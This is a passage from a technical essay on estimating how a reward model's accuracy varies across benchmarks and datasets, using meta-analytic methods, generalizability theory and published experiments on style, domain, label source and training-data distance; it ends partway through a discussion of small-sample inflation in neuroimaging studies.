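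The value of r is unknown. Published correlations between benchmarks measure whether reward models that do well on one benchmark also do well on another, which is a different quantity. They also vary widely. Across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, the correlation between RewardBench and RM-Bench was 0.98. Across the eight older open models in the main table by Liu and colleagues, it is 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to 0.7 because there are so few models. The 17 included three very poor models, which stretched the range of scores, while the eight all scored between 89% and 95.1% on RewardBench. Shared prompts don't guarantee similar results, perhaps because RM-Bench pairs its prompts with new and more closely matched responses.

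### Subsets within RewardBench 2

Skywork-Llama's scores vary more across the six domains of RewardBench 2 than across the seven benchmarks. The same is true of the other two reward models, based on the domain scores from Malik and colleagues.

| Domain | Prompts | Skywork-Llama | Skywork-Qwen | INF-ORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6 | 79.9 | 74.1 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 66.3 | 50.0 | 41.9 |
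| Math | 183 | 77.6 | 77.0 | 69.9 |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7 | 94.0 | 96.4 |
| Focus | 495 | 98.4 | 96.4 | 90.3 |
| Ties | 102 | 81.2 | 72.9 | 86.2 |

Skywork-Llama's scores span 32 points here and 19 points across the seven benchmarks. Its lowest score, for precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u," has a standard error of only 3.7 points, so chance can't explain the gap.

Entering the six RewardBench 2 domains as six more studies would be wrong. They come from one research group, and five of them use the same four-response format, so RewardBench 2 would dominate the analysis.

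### The three-level model

A three-level model keeps the subsets separate while recording which benchmark each one belongs to. For subset j of benchmark k, the observed log-odds are

yⱼₖ = μ + ζₖ + ηⱼₖ + εⱼₖ.

The term ζₖ, with variance τ_B², is a shift shared by all the subsets of a benchmark. The term ηⱼₖ, with variance ω², is the subset's deviation from the benchmark's mean, and εⱼₖ is sampling error. The random-effects model used earlier has no separate term for subsets, so when an analyst fits it to benchmark averages over m subsets, its estimate of τ² is roughly τ_B² + ω²/m.

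The right variance for a forecast depends on what the developer wants to predict. SE is the standard error of the overall mean.

| Target of the forecast | Variance |
|---|---|
| Average over a new benchmark with m subsets | τ_B² + ω²/m + SE² |
| One subset of a new benchmark, such as a single-topic dataset | τ_B² + ω² + SE² |
| A new subset of a benchmark already tested | ω² + uncertainty in that benchmark's own mean |

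For Skywork-Llama, the six domains give an ω² of about 1.75 after subtracting sampling variance. The variance between its seven benchmark scores is 0.52. If every benchmark averaged six equally varied subsets, the choice of subsets would account for 1.75/6 = 0.29 of that 0.52, leaving 0.23 for τ_B². Accuracy on a new broad benchmark would then be between 76% and 94% about two thirds of the time. For a single-topic dataset, the range would be 62% to 97%.

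These figures are rough because ω² comes from one benchmark, and other benchmarks can be much more uniform. For example, the published subset scores of an older reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, have a standard deviation in log-odds of 1.34 across the six domains of RewardBench 2 but only 0.29 across the five tests in PPE Correctness, where its accuracy ranges from 52% to 70%. A standard three-level model assumes the same ω² for all benchmarks, so it would describe neither of these well.

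### How the split changed conclusions in ecology

Yang, Noble and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting prediction intervals and distributions for decoding biological generality in meta-analyses*, fitted the three-level model to 512 meta-analyses in ecology and evolution. These contained 109,495 effect sizes from 17,770 studies, many of which measured several effects. In 321 of the meta-analyses, the average effect differed significantly from zero.

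The researchers then calculated two prediction intervals for each of the 321. The interval based on the total variance excluded zero in only 21 (7%). When they left out the variance within studies, the number of apparently general findings rose to 71 (22%) with no change in the data. The probability that a new effect would exceed a modest threshold (the lower confidence limit of the mean) rose from 64% to 71%. Yang and colleagues conclude that ecologists have underestimated how general their findings are.

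That conclusion holds for a study's average effect but not for any single effect the study might measure. Similarly, a developer who plans to use a reward model on a broad mix of prompts can leave out most of ω², but one who only wants to score legal advice can't.

In eLife's public review of *Interpreting prediction intervals and distributions for decoding biological generality in meta-analyses*, reviewers raised two technical objections. The paper's models left out known differences between studies, which could make the prediction intervals too wide or too narrow. The intervals also relied on a t distribution, which tends to make them too narrow when groups differ in size. The second objection applies directly to reward model benchmarks, which have different numbers of subsets.

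### Robust variance estimation

Robust variance estimation requires less knowledge of how results depend on one another. The analyst sorts the results into clusters and assumes only that different clusters are independent. With equal weights, the variance of the mean over K results is estimated as

SE² = G/(G − 1) × Σ (sum of yⱼ − μ̂ within each cluster)² / K²,

where G is the number of clusters and the first factor is a simple correction for having few of them. If the results in a cluster are all high or all low, their deviations add up before squaring and so increase the standard error.

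For Skywork-Llama, we might put RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE Correctness in one cluster, RMB and RewardBench 2 in another, and PPE Preference and JudgeBench each in their own. The standard error rises only from 0.28 to 0.31. But four clusters leave at most three degrees of freedom, so the multiplier rises from 2.45 to 3.18 and the confidence interval for the mean widens from 78%–93% to 72%–95%. Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because robust estimates are unreliable with so few clusters of unequal size.

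The method also corrects only the standard error of the mean. It doesn't estimate τ_B² or ω², so a prediction interval still requires the three-level model. It is sensible to take the variances from that model and the standard error of the mean from the robust formula.

### Related reward models

Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 reward models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. This overlap affects any analysis that treats reward models as a sample, such as an estimate of the correlation between two benchmarks. The 90% rule for dropping saturated benchmarks also depends on which models' scores go into the median. A prediction interval for one reward model isn't affected, because it uses only that model's scores.

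Related models tend to have the same strengths. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on two different preference datasets. The version trained on Skywork's data scored 93.7% on focus and 62.9% on factuality, while the version trained on Tulu's data scored 71.3% and 74.3%. The base model also affects scores. With Skywork's data, a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6% on math, 11 points more than the one built on the Tulu model.

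Models from the same family can still differ a lot. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 and QRM-Gemma-2-27B share a base model and score 94.3% and 94.4% on RewardBench, but 69.4% and 53.4% on RMB. Keeping one model per family would throw away this difference, so it's better to keep them all and add a random effect for each family.

### Variance in agent leaderboards

On a leaderboard, every model is scored on the same tests, so the analyst can separate differences between models from differences between tests. Generalizability theory does this by splitting the variance in scores into components. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out the theory in 1972 for measuring people's behavior. In October 2026, Hardy and colleagues applied it to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents on tasks such as fixing software and booking flights. The data covered 29,923 attempts by 54 models, using 13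 scaffolds, at 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions.

| Source of variance (log-odds scale) | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between benchmarks | 30% |
| Differences between tasks in the same benchmark | 30% |
| Unexplained | 17% |
| Some scaffolds suiting some tasks | 5.5% |
| Differences between scaffolds | 4% |
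| Some models suiting some tasks | 4% |
| Differences between models | 3% |
| Some models suiting some benchmarks | 1.5% |
| Other combinations | 5.5% |

The two largest components don't disturb a ranking, because a hard benchmark or task lowers every model's score. Rankings change when a model does unusually well on a particular benchmark, task or scaffold. Hardy and colleagues measure reliability as the squared correlation between the observed scores and the differences that would persist across all similar tests. With one scaffold, it is

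M / [M + S + (B + C)/n_b + R/(n_b nᵢ)],

where M is the variance between models, S, B and C are the variances of the model-scaffold, model-benchmark and three-way combinations, and R covers individual tasks. There are n_b benchmarks with nᵢ tasks each.

Adding tasks shrinks only the last term. The contributions of B and C to the denominator shrink only when benchmarks are added. The published standard deviations imply values of about 0.61 for M, 0.13 for S, 0.27 for B and 0.30 for C. With unlimited tasks, these values give a reliability of about 0.46 on one benchmark and 0.76 on nine. The paper projects a similar rise, from 0.44 to 0.75, when a fixed number of tasks is spread over nine benchmarks.

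Running everything costs more than $47,000, while running only 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost about $8,100, with a projected reliability of 0.71.

The same limit applies when people repeat a test on the same problems instead of adding new ones. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 language models five times on each of 99 programming problems, with each of two prompts. About 80% of problems had the same outcome in all five runs. Unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model. Generative reward models, which can also give different answers on different runs, probably have a similar limit.

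The projection of 0.75 warrants caution. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, which makes the scaffold components hard to estimate. Hardy and colleagues also treat the same model at two reasoning settings as two models with independent effects. This is another case of the lineage problem, although removing any single model barely changed the variance shares. Removing one benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard, had a much bigger effect on reliability, so the quality of the benchmarks matters as well as their number.

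Evidence from other benchmarks is encouraging but limited. Rankings based on the estimated model effects had a mean rank correlation of 0.79 with four other agent benchmarks, compared with 0.46 for rankings by average score. Each comparison included only 6 to 20 models, and none of the four differences was clearly distinguishable from chance.

### The same calculation for reward models

A simpler version of this analysis can use the scores of the eight older open reward models in Liu and colleagues' table. Scalar reward models have no scaffolds, so there are only three components. The figures below are illustrative and in percentage points.

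| Source of variance | Variance | Standard deviation, points |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between benchmarks | 111 | 10.5 |
| Differences between reward models | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Some reward models suiting some benchmarks, plus sampling error | 9.0 | 3.0 |

The reliability of a ranking from one benchmark is 4.9/(4.9 + 9.0), or 0.35. Sampling error makes up about 1.5 of the 9.0, so unlimited response pairs would raise reliability only to 0.39. Using all seven benchmarks raises it to 0.79. Adding benchmarks therefore seems to improve a ranking of reward models far more than adding items does, which was also the main lesson from agents. The exact values are uncertain because there are only eight models, at least three of which are closely related.

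Absolute accuracy is harder to predict than rankings. The reliability of absolute scores includes the variance between benchmarks in its denominator, which the reliability of rankings leaves out, and it is only 0.22 even with all seven benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues likewise found that absolute scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine agent benchmarks. Much of the low reliability here comes from RewardBench. Removing it reduces the share of total variance due to differences between benchmarks from 89% to 42%.

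The formula also assumes that each additional benchmark is independent of the others. Adding ReWordBench and M-RewardBench would raise the projected reliability of the ranking from 0.79 to 0.83, but the real gain would probably be smaller because both reuse RewardBench's prompts.

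## Explaining the variance by features of the datasets

The random-effects model treats the gap between Skywork-Llama's 96.4% on RewardBench and its 77.3% on PPE Preference as random variation. But the two benchmarks differ in documented ways, such as where the prompts came from and who labeled the responses. Meta-regression adds such features, called moderators, to the model and estimates how much of τ² they account for. If they account for a lot, knowing an untested dataset's features can narrow the forecast for it.

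### Adding a moderator to the model

With one moderator, the model for the log-odds on dataset k is

yₖ = β₀ + β₁xₖ + ζₖ + εₖ, where ζₖ ~ N(0, τ²_res).

Here xₖ is the value of the feature, such as 1 for datasets with human labels and 0 for the rest. The coefficient β₁ is the difference in log-odds that goes with the feature, and τ²_res is the between-dataset variance that remains. The share of variance explained is

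R² = 1 − τ²_res / τ².

RewardBench and RM-Bench both use prompts from AlpacaEval, as noted in the previous section. If x is 1 for those two datasets and 0 for the other five, Skywork-Llama's mean log-odds are 2.92 when x is 1 and 1.55 when x is 0, or accuracies of 95% and 82%. Including x reduces the variance from 0.53 to 0.10 and τ from 0.73 to 0.31, so this feature seems to explain 82% of the variance.

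Another feature, the source of the labels, explains none of the variance. The labels in PPE Preference and RMB are mostly votes or ratings, while most of the other benchmarks rely more on checked answers. Splitting the seven benchmarks this way leaves a variance of 0.54, slightly more than without the split, so R² is set to zero.

### The limits of seven datasets

The 82% is much weaker evidence than it looks. The AlpacaEval feature marks the two benchmarks where Skywork-Llama scores highest, and anyone choosing features today can already see the scores. There are 21 ways to pick two benchmarks out of seven, so a meaningless feature that marks two has a 1 in 21 chance of marking the top two. A permutation test, which compares the real result with every possible reshuffling of the feature, therefore gives a p-value of 0.048. An ordinary t-test gives about 0.004, but it assumes that the remaining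 variation is normally distributed. If an analyst tried even two features and corrected for it, the threshold would drop to 0.025, and no feature that marks only two of the seven benchmarks could pass the permutation test at that threshold.

The same feature explains 55% of the variance for Skywork-Qwen and 43% for INF-ORM. These results aren't independent confirmation either, since the benchmarks are the same.

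A common rule of thumb requires about ten studies per moderator, which would allow no moderators here. According to *Consensus-based recommendations for investigating clinical heterogeneity in systematic reviews*, the rule comes from regressions on individual patients, and nobody had tested it for meta-regression. *An empirical study using permutation-based resampling in meta-regression* started with models that had only 5 to 6.25 trials per moderator, and permutation tests and standard methods still selected the same final models. But agreement between two methods doesn't mean either found a real effect. *Most published meta-regression analyses based on aggregate data suffer from methodological pitfalls* examined 81 meta-regressions and counted fewer than five trials per moderator as overfitting, a threshold it describes as conservative.

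*The efficacy of fish oil supplements in the treatment of depression* criticizes a typical case, a meta-analysis of 13 trials that tested nine moderators and reported two as significant, with p-values of 0.044 and 0.009. Neither is significant after correction for nine tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.006. Even if none of nine independent moderators has any effect, there is a 37% chance that at least one will reach the usual 5% level.

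More datasets would reduce false findings but wouldn't fix confounding. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, a 2026 tutorial, points out that comparing groups of studies is observational even when every study is a randomized trial. PPE Preference is the only one of the seven benchmarks with votes from chatbot users, and the only one built from Chatbot Arena conversations. If a reward model does badly on it, a meta-regression can't show whether the cause is noisy votes or hard conversations.

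Regressions across reward models are easier to fit than regressions across datasets because there are more reward models than datasets. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi et al., 2025) trained reward models from 40 base models and predicted their RewardBench scores from the base models' size and results on other tests. The final regression kept five predictors: two coding tests, a safety test, an instruction-following test, and the number of parameters. It can help a developer choose a base model, but it can't predict how one reward model's performance will differ between datasets, because the base model is the same for all of them.

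For the datasets themselves, the best evidence comes from experiments that change one feature on purpose. The main candidates are style and length, subject domain, the source of the responses and labels, and distance from the training data. (Dataset size is another, though it mostly raises questions about how results get reported.)

### Style and length

The evidence is strongest for style, because Liu, Yao and colleagues designed RM-Bench to isolate it. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, both written in three versions: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. In the chat domain, correct responses average 40, 351 and 423 tokens, respectively. GPT-4o produced the plain-text version by removing the formatting from the original, and the short one by summarizing it.

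Comparing every correct version with every incorrect version gives a 3×3 grid of results. In the three "normal" comparisons, the styles match. In the three "easy" ones, the correct response is longer or more heavily formatted, and in the three "hard" ones, the incorrect response is. The prompts and underlying answers stay the same, so any difference in results between easy and hard comes from style.

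The table gives accuracies in percent. The last row comes from Liu, Yao and colleagues, and the other rows come from Liu and colleagues, who trained the Skywork models.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 2.40 |
| INF-ORM | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 2.30 |
| Skywork-Qwen | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 1.58 |
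| Skywork-Llama | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 1.62 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | −0.52 |

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 loses 47 points between the easy and hard conditions, while Skywork-Llama loses only 10.5. In log-odds, though, Skywork-Llama's loss is as large as Skywork-Qwen's, and more than twice its own τ of 0.73 across the seven benchmarks. Differences in style could therefore produce a lot of the variation between benchmarks, even for Skywork-Llama, one of the most robust models available when Liu and colleagues tested it.

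The effect of style also depends on the reward model. SOLAR, a chat model, does better when the wrong answer is longer, so its coefficient for style has the opposite sign. Analysts should estimate the coefficient separately for each reward model rather than take one from the literature.

These figures probably overstate the effect on ordinary data, where the two responses rarely differ in length by a factor of ten. The content also isn't perfectly constant, because a summary can drop the detail that made a response right or wrong.

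### Subject domain

Among the 20 best reward models in the original RM-Bench results, accuracy ranges from 79% to 96% on safety and from 50% to 59% on code. The effect of subject here is partly confounded with how different the two responses in a pair are. Most of the safety pairs contrast a refusal with a harmful answer, while each code pair contains two programs by the same language model, one of which fails its tests.

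Safety has no such advantage in *RMGAP*, where the responses to a prompt differ mainly in style. The best scalar model scores about the same on safety as on chat, and about 7 points lower on reasoning (65.9%). When there are four responses to choose from, the reasoning score falls to 42.0%, roughly 14 points below chat.

A reward model's results on the same subject can differ between benchmarks. Math is Skywork-Llama's best subject on JudgeBench, at 89.3%, but its second-worst domain on RewardBench 2, at 77.6%. Part of the difference comes from the benchmarks' formats, and the JudgeBench figure covers only about 56 pairs. Still, a moderator coded only as "math" would average over two quite different kinds of test.

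### The source of the responses and labels

Moving a reward model to a new dataset changes both the prompts and the responses. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, separated the two changes by machine-translating English texts into French, Spanish and German. Their small reward model judged summaries, so each prompt was a text to summarize.

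| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

Translating the responses reduced accuracy more than three times as much as translating the prompts. The model also became overconfident with translated responses. The average gap between its confidence and accuracy rose from 14.5 to 20.0 percentage points, whereas with translated prompts it fell to 10.8. Translation is only one kind of shift, and it may have introduced errors that made some original labels wrong. But the result suggests a moderator describing the responses could be more useful than one describing the topic of the prompts.

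Responses might matter so much because of a pattern that Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) found in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. Their reward models typically preferred low-perplexity responses, meaning text that a language model assigns high probability. This preference would help when the better response is also the more predictable one, and hurt when it isn't. Across the 69 pairs of training and test datasets they built, the models sometimes generalized well between very different subjects. For example, a reward model trained on Python programming tasks got 84% on questions about US history. But the models often failed on datasets that tested for a specific mistake, such as choosing a wrong answer because the prompt offered a reward for it. On 6 of the 15 hardest shifts, even the better training methods scored close to chance or below it.

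The evidence on labels is harder to interpret. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto et al., 2024) trained each reward model on one of three datasets and tested it on five others. GPT-4 labeled two of the six datasets, and people labeled the rest. The averages below are calculated from the published scores for the smallest model, Gemma-2B, and exclude scores on the dataset each reward model was trained on.

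| Training dataset | Tests with GPT-4 labels | Tests with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (human labels) | 67.0% | 57.3% |
| HH-RLHF (human labels) | 66.4% | 60.7% |
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4 labels) | 69.7% | 64.3% |

Accuracy is 5 to 10 points higher on tests labeled by GPT-4 than on tests labeled by humans, even for models trained on human labels. This may be because human judgments are noisier. But the human-labeled tests also include summaries of Reddit posts and long answers to questions, so the tasks differ as well as the labelers. The UltraFeedback model is an exception. It scored 74.4% on Chatbot Arena, which is labeled by humans, and this was its best result outside its own dataset.

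A cleaner test would be to have people and GPT-4 each label the same pairs, then compare a reward model's accuracy on the two sets of labels.

### Distance from the training data

Reward models usually do worse on datasets unlike the ones they learned from, but a smaller drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a model does better on new datasets. Lin and colleagues reported results for ordinary reward models with nine combinations of base model and training dataset. Accuracy fell by 3 to 14 points from the held-out part of the training dataset to the average of the other five datasets. The drop was smallest for models trained on HH-RLHF, at 3 to 7 points, because they scored only about 71% on HH-RLHF itself. They averaged 64% to 68% on the other datasets, much like the rest of the models.

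(The main aim of the paper was to compare ordinary reward models with the implicit ones produced by direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The implicit models lost about 3 points more on new datasets.)

It is therefore better to hold the test dataset fixed and change the training dataset. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this with three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They studied weak-to-strong training, in which a large model learns from labels produced by a smaller one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They also trained the large models on the original labels, which removes the effect of weak supervision. The tables show the results, in percent, for Llama-3.1-8B trained on the original labels.

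| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Harmless | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5 | 92.6 | 90.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9 | 89.3 | 81.2 |
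| RAIL | 70.2 | 96.5 | 91.1 |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 drops from 79.3% on that dataset to 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, a fall of 18.3 points. Even a model trained on Anthropic Helpful gets only 72.6% on it, so about 6.7 of those points reflect a harder test and about 11.6 reflect the mismatch with the training data.

Averaged over all such pairs and two model families, a reward model trained on a different dataset from the one it was tested on scored 5.2 points lower than one trained on the matching dataset. Recalculated separately, the gap is 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the models trained on other datasets even beat the one trained on it, with both Llama and Qwen. The choice of test dataset accounts for 89% of the variation in the harmlessness table and 41% in the helpfulness table. A moderator for distance would therefore explain a good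 deal of the variance for helpfulness but very little for harmlessness.

With the simplest method, weak labels lowered accuracy on new datasets by another 1.2 points. The Llama model trained this way on HelpSteer3 scored 75.7% on HelpSteer3 and 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, barely better than guessing. Le and colleagues' own method, which penalizes a model when its internal representations move too far from those it started with, reduced the extra drop to 0.2 points but did not change the 5.2-point gap between datasets.

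None of these experiments shows what "distance" consists of. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets differ in prompts, response styles, labeling methods and standards of preference all at once. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. The preferred response is the longer one in 59% of pairs in Anthropic Helpful but 34% in RAIL, so a reward model that always chose the longer response would do slightly better than chance on Anthropic Helpful and well below chance on RAIL.

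*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proposes a measure of distance that doesn't depend on listing such features. Take any two candidate reward functions, f and g. Their connectivity score is

(average squared disagreement on the training pairs) / (variance of f − g across responses to the same test prompt),

and the connectivity of the training data is the lowest score that any two candidates can get. If it is close to zero, two reward functions can agree about almost everything in training and still rank the test responses differently, so the training data can't determine which is right. The paper proves a lower limit on accuracy that rises with connectivity and with the margin, the true difference in quality between the responses.

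To try this on real data, the researchers trained four versions of a simple reward model, each on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset, and tested them all on UltraFeedback. Another reward model, Skywork-Llama, supplied the test labels, so accuracy here means agreement with that model.

| Training dataset | Margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
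| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Connectivity helps explain why SHP, a dataset of Reddit comments, beat the two safety-focused datasets despite its smaller margin. But PKU-SafeRLHF has lower values than HH-RLHF on both measures and did no worse. With four data points, two explanatory variables could fit almost any pattern. Connectivity is promising as a moderator mainly because researchers can calculate it for any dataset before testing a reward model on it, if they have the training data.

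### Forecasts for a dataset with known features

A moderator changes both the center and the width of the prediction interval. For a new dataset with feature value x₀, the interval is

β̂₀ + β̂₁x₀ ± t × √(τ²_res + SE₀²),

where SE₀ is the standard error of the predicted mean at x₀. With one moderator, t has K − 2 degrees of freedom, so it rises from 2.45 to 2.57 for seven datasets. The table applies this to Skywork-Llama with the two features tried at the start of the section.

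| Forecast for a new dataset | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|
| No moderator | 51% to 98% |
| Shares prompts with AlpacaEval | 87% to 98% |
| Doesn't share prompts with AlpacaEval | 66% to 92% |
| Labels are mostly votes or ratings | 31% to 98% |

If the AlpacaEval relation were real, it would make the forecasts far more useful. In the last row, the moderator explains none of the variance, and the interval is wider than it was without the moderator because the mean for vote-labeled datasets is estimated from only two benchmarks, which makes SE₀ large. The 66% to 92% interval doesn't account for how the feature was chosen, so its real coverage is probably below 95%.

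Item-level results can compensate for the shortage of datasets. RM-Bench has more than a thousand prompts with controlled styles, enough to estimate the effect of style on one reward model quite precisely. An analyst can then reweight the results to match a new dataset. Suppose every pair in the new dataset had a style gap like those in RM-Bench, and the preferred response had the richer style in 59% of them. The expected score for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 would be 0.59 × 88.9 + 0.41 × 42.1, or about 70%. If that share were 34%, as it is for length in RAIL, the forecast would be 58%. For Skywork-Llama, the two forecasts are 93% and 90%.

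Reweighting assumes that style has the same effect on the new prompts as on the old ones. It also requires knowing which response is better in at least a sample of pairs, and a developer who has labeled a few hundred pairs can measure accuracy on them directly. Reweighting is more useful when the style gap is known in advance, for example when the reward model will compare responses from a language model that always uses Markdown with responses from one that never does.

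Neither method can estimate the effect of a feature that none of the tested datasets contain. If no benchmark includes legal advice, for example, a regression has no coefficient for it.

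## Dataset size and reported accuracy

A reward model's expected accuracy is the same on a random half of a benchmark as on the whole benchmark. If accuracy varies with dataset size, the cause must be something else that differs between small and large datasets. In medicine, small studies often report larger effects than big ones, and analysts tend to suspect publication bias, meaning that studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. The usual checks for publication bias work badly on accuracies, and there is reason to expect the opposite pattern for reward models, with lower accuracy on smaller datasets.

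### Funnel plots and Egger's test

A funnel plot shows each study's effect size on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, with the smallest errors at the top. Large studies cluster near the top and small ones scatter widely below, so the points form a symmetrical upside-down funnel if there is no bias. If small studies with poor results are missing, one of the bottom corners is empty.

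Egger's test, from 1997, checks for this asymmetry with a regression. Haghnejad and Farahati (2024), in *An Overview of Meta-Analytic Methods for Economic Research*, write it as

yₖ = a + b × SEₖ + error,

with weights of 1/SEₖ². The constant a is the expected result of a study so large that its standard error is zero. The coefficient b is zero for a symmetrical funnel and positive if less precise studies report larger effects. Haghnejad and Farahati cite a rule of thumb that calls publication bias "severe" when b is statistically significant and greater than 2.

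But asymmetry has several possible causes. Sterne, Sutton and colleagues (2011), in *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses*, write that researchers often wrongly equate it with publication bias. Small trials can easily go unpublished, and a researcher who tries several analyses is more likely to find a large effect in a small sample. But the treatment may also work better in small trials, for example because their patients are at higher risk and benefit more, or because staff deliver the treatment more carefully. Asymmetry can also arise by chance.

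Trials of intravenous magnesium after heart attacks show how much the cause of a difference between small and large studies matters. A meta-analysis of small trials found that magnesium saved lives, but the much larger ISIS-4 trial found no benefit. When the trials are combined, a common-effect analysis gives ISIS-4 90% of the weight and shows no benefit, while a random-effects analysis gives the small trials most of the weight and shows a benefit. Sterne and colleagues doubt that publication bias explains all of the difference, because many of the favorable small trials were not statistically significant. Poor methods in those trials or later improvements in standard care could also explain it.

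### Why the standard error misleads

The standard error of an accuracy depends on the accuracy itself. With 350 items, the standard error in log-odds is 0.13 at 80% accuracy and 0.25 at 95%. The table shows five imaginary datasets, each with 350 items.

| Accuracy | Log-odds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.18 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.25 |

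Egger's test gives a b of about 20 for these datasets (p = 0.01). By the rule of thumb, this indicates severe publication bias, even though the datasets are the same size and none are missing. The artifact reverses when accuracy is expressed in percentages, because the standard error falls from 2.1 percentage points at 80% accuracy to 1.2 at 95%.

Hunter, Saratzis and colleagues (2014), in *In meta-analyses of proportion studies, funnel plots*, found the same problem in simulations of proportions close to 0 or 1. Funnel plots were lopsided even without publication bias, but became symmetrical when the researchers plotted study size instead of precision. *The performance of tests of publication bias and other sample size effects* (2005) similarly warns that, in meta-analyses of medical tests, publication bias tests based on standard errors can be seriously misleading. It recommends a regression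 on effective sample size, which allows for unequal numbers of sick and healthy people. *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing*, the meta-analysis of satellite studies, cites the problem and doesn't try to quantify publication bias.

The artifact can make many studies appear to be missing. *Standardized mean differences cause funnel plot distortion in publication bias assessments* (Zwetsloot, Van Der Naald and colleagues, 2017) examined an effect size common in animal research, the difference between two group means divided by their standard deviation. The standard error of this measure also grows with the effect. In one real dataset of 785 results, a popular correction method added 196 supposedly missing studies with this effect size and none with the raw difference. In simulations of 30 small studies with a large true effect and no bias,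 Egger's test found asymmetry 67% of the time. Replacing the standard error with 1/√n reduced false positives to about 5%.

The same remedy suits reward models. The regression becomes

yₖ = a + b/√nₖ + ζₖ + εₖ,

with ζₖ and εₖ as in the random-effects model. For benchmarks with clusters of related comparisons, n should be the effective number of items.

### Power with ten datasets

Even with the right measure of size, the test has too little data. Sterne and colleagues advise against any asymmetry test with fewer than ten studies, and say the minimum may be much higher when true effects vary a lot. Simmonds (2015), in *Quantifying the risk of error when interpreting funnel plots*, simulated meta-analyses that were missing small studies with poor results. Egger's test detected the problem at least half the time only when the bias was extreme or there were many studies, such as more than 50.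 Those simulations assumed every study had the same true effect. Adding a between-study variance (τ²) of 0.25 reduced the test's power considerably, and Skywork-Llama's τ² is about twice that.

Suppose a small-study effect raised a reward model's accuracy from 80% on a very large dataset to 87% on one with 350 items. With ten datasets of between 350 and 26,000 items and a τ of 0.72, the regression on 1/√n would detect the effect only about 9% of the time, compared with a false-positive rate of 5%. Detecting it 80% of the time would require roughly 270 datasets.

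A funnel plot of the same data wouldn't help much either. Sterne and colleagues note that when differences between studies are much larger than sampling error, the plot is shaped like a cylinder instead of a funnel. For log-odds ratios with a τ² above 0.1, they found only one test that works reasonably well, a random-effects version based on the arcsine transformation.

Other methods test for suspiciously few statistically nonsignificant results. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) tested two of them in simulations and found only modest power under many realistic conditions, even with 1,000 studies. These methods are also hard to apply to reward models, because benchmark scores have no obvious significance threshold that would determine whether they are published.

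### Small samples in scientific machine learning

The best evidence that small samples can inflate accuracy comes from medical research that uses machine learning. Published accuracy there often falls as samples grow, even though more training data should make a classifier better. In 2018, 49 teams competed to identify people with depression from brain scans of 2,240 people. Their accuracies on a large independent test set were between 60% and 65%, whereas many smaller studies had reported 80% or more.

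Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Misestimation of Machine Learning Performance in Neuroimaging Studies of Depression*, used 1,868 of those scans to find out why. A simple classifier trained and tested on all of them was right 61% of the time. The researchers then drew smaller samples, 1,000 of each size, and varied the training and test data separately. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracies they got.

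| What they varied | 20 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data together | 10% to 95% | 35% to 81% |
| Training data only | 32% to 69% | 51% to 70% |
| Test data only | 35% to 95% | 51% to 79% |

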